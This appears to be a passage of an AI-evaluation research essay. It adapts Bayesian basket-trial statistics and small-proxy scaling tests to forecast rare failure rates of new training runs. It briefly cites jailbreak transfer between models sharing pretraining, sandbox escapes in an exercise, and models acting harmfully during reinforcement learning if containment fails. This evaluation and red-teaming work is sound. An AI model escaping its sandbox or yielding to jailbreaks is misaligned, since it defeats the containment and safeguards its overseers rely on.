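Borrowing helped less than these errors might suggest. When the drug worked in every group, separate analyses detected the effect 88.0% of the time on average, and EXNEX detected it 92.2% of the time. Daniells and colleagues also found that the usual starting weight of 50% changes too little in response to the data. They proposed setting the weights according to how similar the groups' results are. The strictest version of this method kept false positives at 11.2% or below and detected an effect in 89.8% of groups when the drug worked in all of them. The method can't be used for an untested frontier run, which has no results to compare.

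EXNEX can produce more or fewer false positives than separate analyses, depending on how many groups have a real effect. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019) simulated trials of a drug in six patient groups. When the drug worked in none of them, separate analyses wrongly recommended it for at least one group in 2.8% of trials, and EXNEX did so in 0.01%. When the drug worked in four groups, the error rates were 0.9% for separate analyses and 2.5% for EXNEX.

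A method that allows for non-exchangeability, such as EXNEX, can still behave like one that assumes exchangeability. Schmitt and Baumann (2024), in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*, tuned seven designs to maximize the average number of correct decisions. The tuning gave EXNEX a prior weight of 80% or 90% on exchangeability, and it then behaved almost exactly like the ordinary hierarchical model. They had set the chance of at least one false positive to 5% for a drug that worked in no group. When the drug failed in two small groups and worked in three larger ones, that chance rose to between 24% and 61%, depending on the design.

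The design that did best overall used a power prior. Its advantage was modest, at 4.2 correct decisions out of 5 compared with 4.1 for EXNEX when group sizes differed moderately. A power prior raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power between 0 and 1, so with a power of 0.001, a million prompts to an older model count as a thousand. Schmitt and Baumann also capped the power so that a large group could never count as more observations than the small group had. A similar cap would be sensible for language models, because evaluators may have millions of results from an old model and a few hundred from a new one.

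The same trade-off appears in bias. In Wojciekowski's simulations, when one group had a true rate of 50% and the other three had 10%, EXNEX estimated the first group's rate at 46.7% on average and that of another group of the same size at 12.2%. These errors are small for a trial looking for a large effect. For a rare failure, pulling the estimate towards safer runs could matter much more, because the new run's own data are so weak.

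Other statistical models allow more complicated relationships. In *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions*, Kane, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimate a separate probability of exchangeability for every pair of groups, which would suit AI models from several lineages. However, eight AI models form 28 pairs, which gives about 268 million possible patterns of exchangeability. In *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2025) let groups be exchangeable for a drug's side effects but not for its benefits, or the reverse. Something similar seems necessary for Anthropic's models, since their order mattered for sandbox escapes but not obviously for harmful actions in the cybersecurity exercise.

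### Testing the proxies on a held-out size

Researchers can't tell from proxy runs alone whether the results apply at larger scale. König and colleagues stress that predictions across scale have to be verified with larger runs, and they cite a case in which developers successfully predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. A developer can do a smaller version of this test by training several runs at each of a few sizes, then using the smaller runs to predict the average failure rate and its spread at the largest size before looking at the largest runs' results.

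The refusal study in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* provides an example. The extra correlation between models that share a base model rose slightly from 150 million to 300 million parameters. Extending that rise to 1 billion gives about 0.22, but the 95% interval for the measured value was 0.160 to 0.183. The trend from the small models would have had the wrong sign. (The interval covers only the choice of prompts, and there were just three pretraining runs per size, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the miss.)

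A passed test is weaker evidence than it looks when there are few runs. With ten runs at the small size and ten at the held-out size, a standard 5% test detects a difference in spread only if one standard deviation is about twice the other. If c is really 2, the test will miss it half the time. With τ = 1, the typical failure rates would have to differ by a factor of at least 2.6 for a test to detect a discrepancy.

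Small models can still be useful for prediction after a failed test, because poor tuning may have caused the failure. Lourie and colleagues fitted a curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, validated it on larger ones and tested it at 268 million. They found no visible trend to extrapolate with 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings per size, but their prediction was accurate with 256. Poor tuning had hidden the trend because small models are especially sensitive to their settings. Even with good tuning, curves fitted to separate samples agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it.

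Held-out results can also help correct a proxy. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) evaluates smaller proxies for large commercial models that predict clicks and conversions. On seven held-out changes to the larger model, the raw proxy's average error for one click prediction was 2.15 times the noise level. A learned statistical correction reduced that error by 67%. For one conversion prediction, the same method reduced the error by only 10%, so a correction that works for one outcome may do little for another. Such corrections also require results from the large model, and a frontier developer has very few.

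The test doesn't cover the jump from the held-out size to the frontier. Suppose it suggests that δ has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each tenfold increase in size, and the frontier run is a thousand times larger. If the errors in the three steps are independent, ω is 0.87. If they are perfectly correlated, ω is 1.5. With c = τ = 1, the 95th percentile is 9 times the median in the first case and 19 times in the second.

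This gives a way to choose between running more seeds and training larger models. When developers increase data in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. By Lourie and colleagues' figures, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 1,024 at 34 million. The table compares four plans that use equal compute, for a frontier run with a trillion parameters. It assumes that c = τ = 1 and that only the runs in the plan determine m.

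| Plan | 95th percentile if errors are independent | 95th percentile if errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs at 0.3 billion | 10 | 28 |
| 10 runs at 1 billion | 9 | 20 |
| 3 runs at 1.8 billion | 10 | 19 |
| 1 run at 3.2 billion | 14 | 22 |

The single large run does poorly in the first column because its run effect adds so much noise. The hundred small runs do poorly in the second because the jump to the frontier is longer. Three runs and ten runs are nearly equal for predicting the average, but ten give a much better estimate of τ. A sensible plan would therefore put most of the compute into about ten runs at the largest size the budget allows and use the rest for many runs at two or three much smaller sizes. This plan won't help with a failure that first appears above its largest size.

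### Reporting only on the tested model

Because so much of the forecast rests on judgement, an evaluator could reasonably report results for the tested model and stop there. That report needs no δ, ω or c, so nobody can mistake an assumption in it for a measurement. The refusal study supports this caution. A model's responses to 50 random prompts were enough to identify which of 75 pretraining runs it came from with 98% accuracy. A prompt that got past one model at least nine times in ten did so on another fine-tune of the same base model in 75% of cases, but on a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe in only 61%. The study concludes that a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, meaning a fresh search for prompts that cause failures.

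Developers still have to decide whether to train again, and with which recipe. If they have only the tested model's result and assume that a retrained model will match it, their forecast leaves out the run effect. The old and new runs each have their own run effect, even if the recipe stays the same. With c = τ = 1 and no other information, the 95th percentile for the new run is 10 times the old run's rate.

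Choosing between recipes raises the same problem, because a developer who picks the recipe of the safer tested model is relying on a forecast, even if it is unstated. In the refusal study, 23.4% of comparisons that used one model from each of two data recipes reversed the ranking based on six models per recipe. Using three base models per recipe reduced the standard error of a recipe's average from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

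How much a poor forecast matters depends on when the new model could cause harm. If it can't do damage before evaluators have tested it, the forecast only affects whether the developer wastes compute on a model it can't release. Reinforcement learning may be different, because a model can take harmful actions during training if its containment fails. OpenAI faced that risk when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run to gather evidence from smaller ones. A policy of reporting only on finished models would have given it no evidence for that decision.
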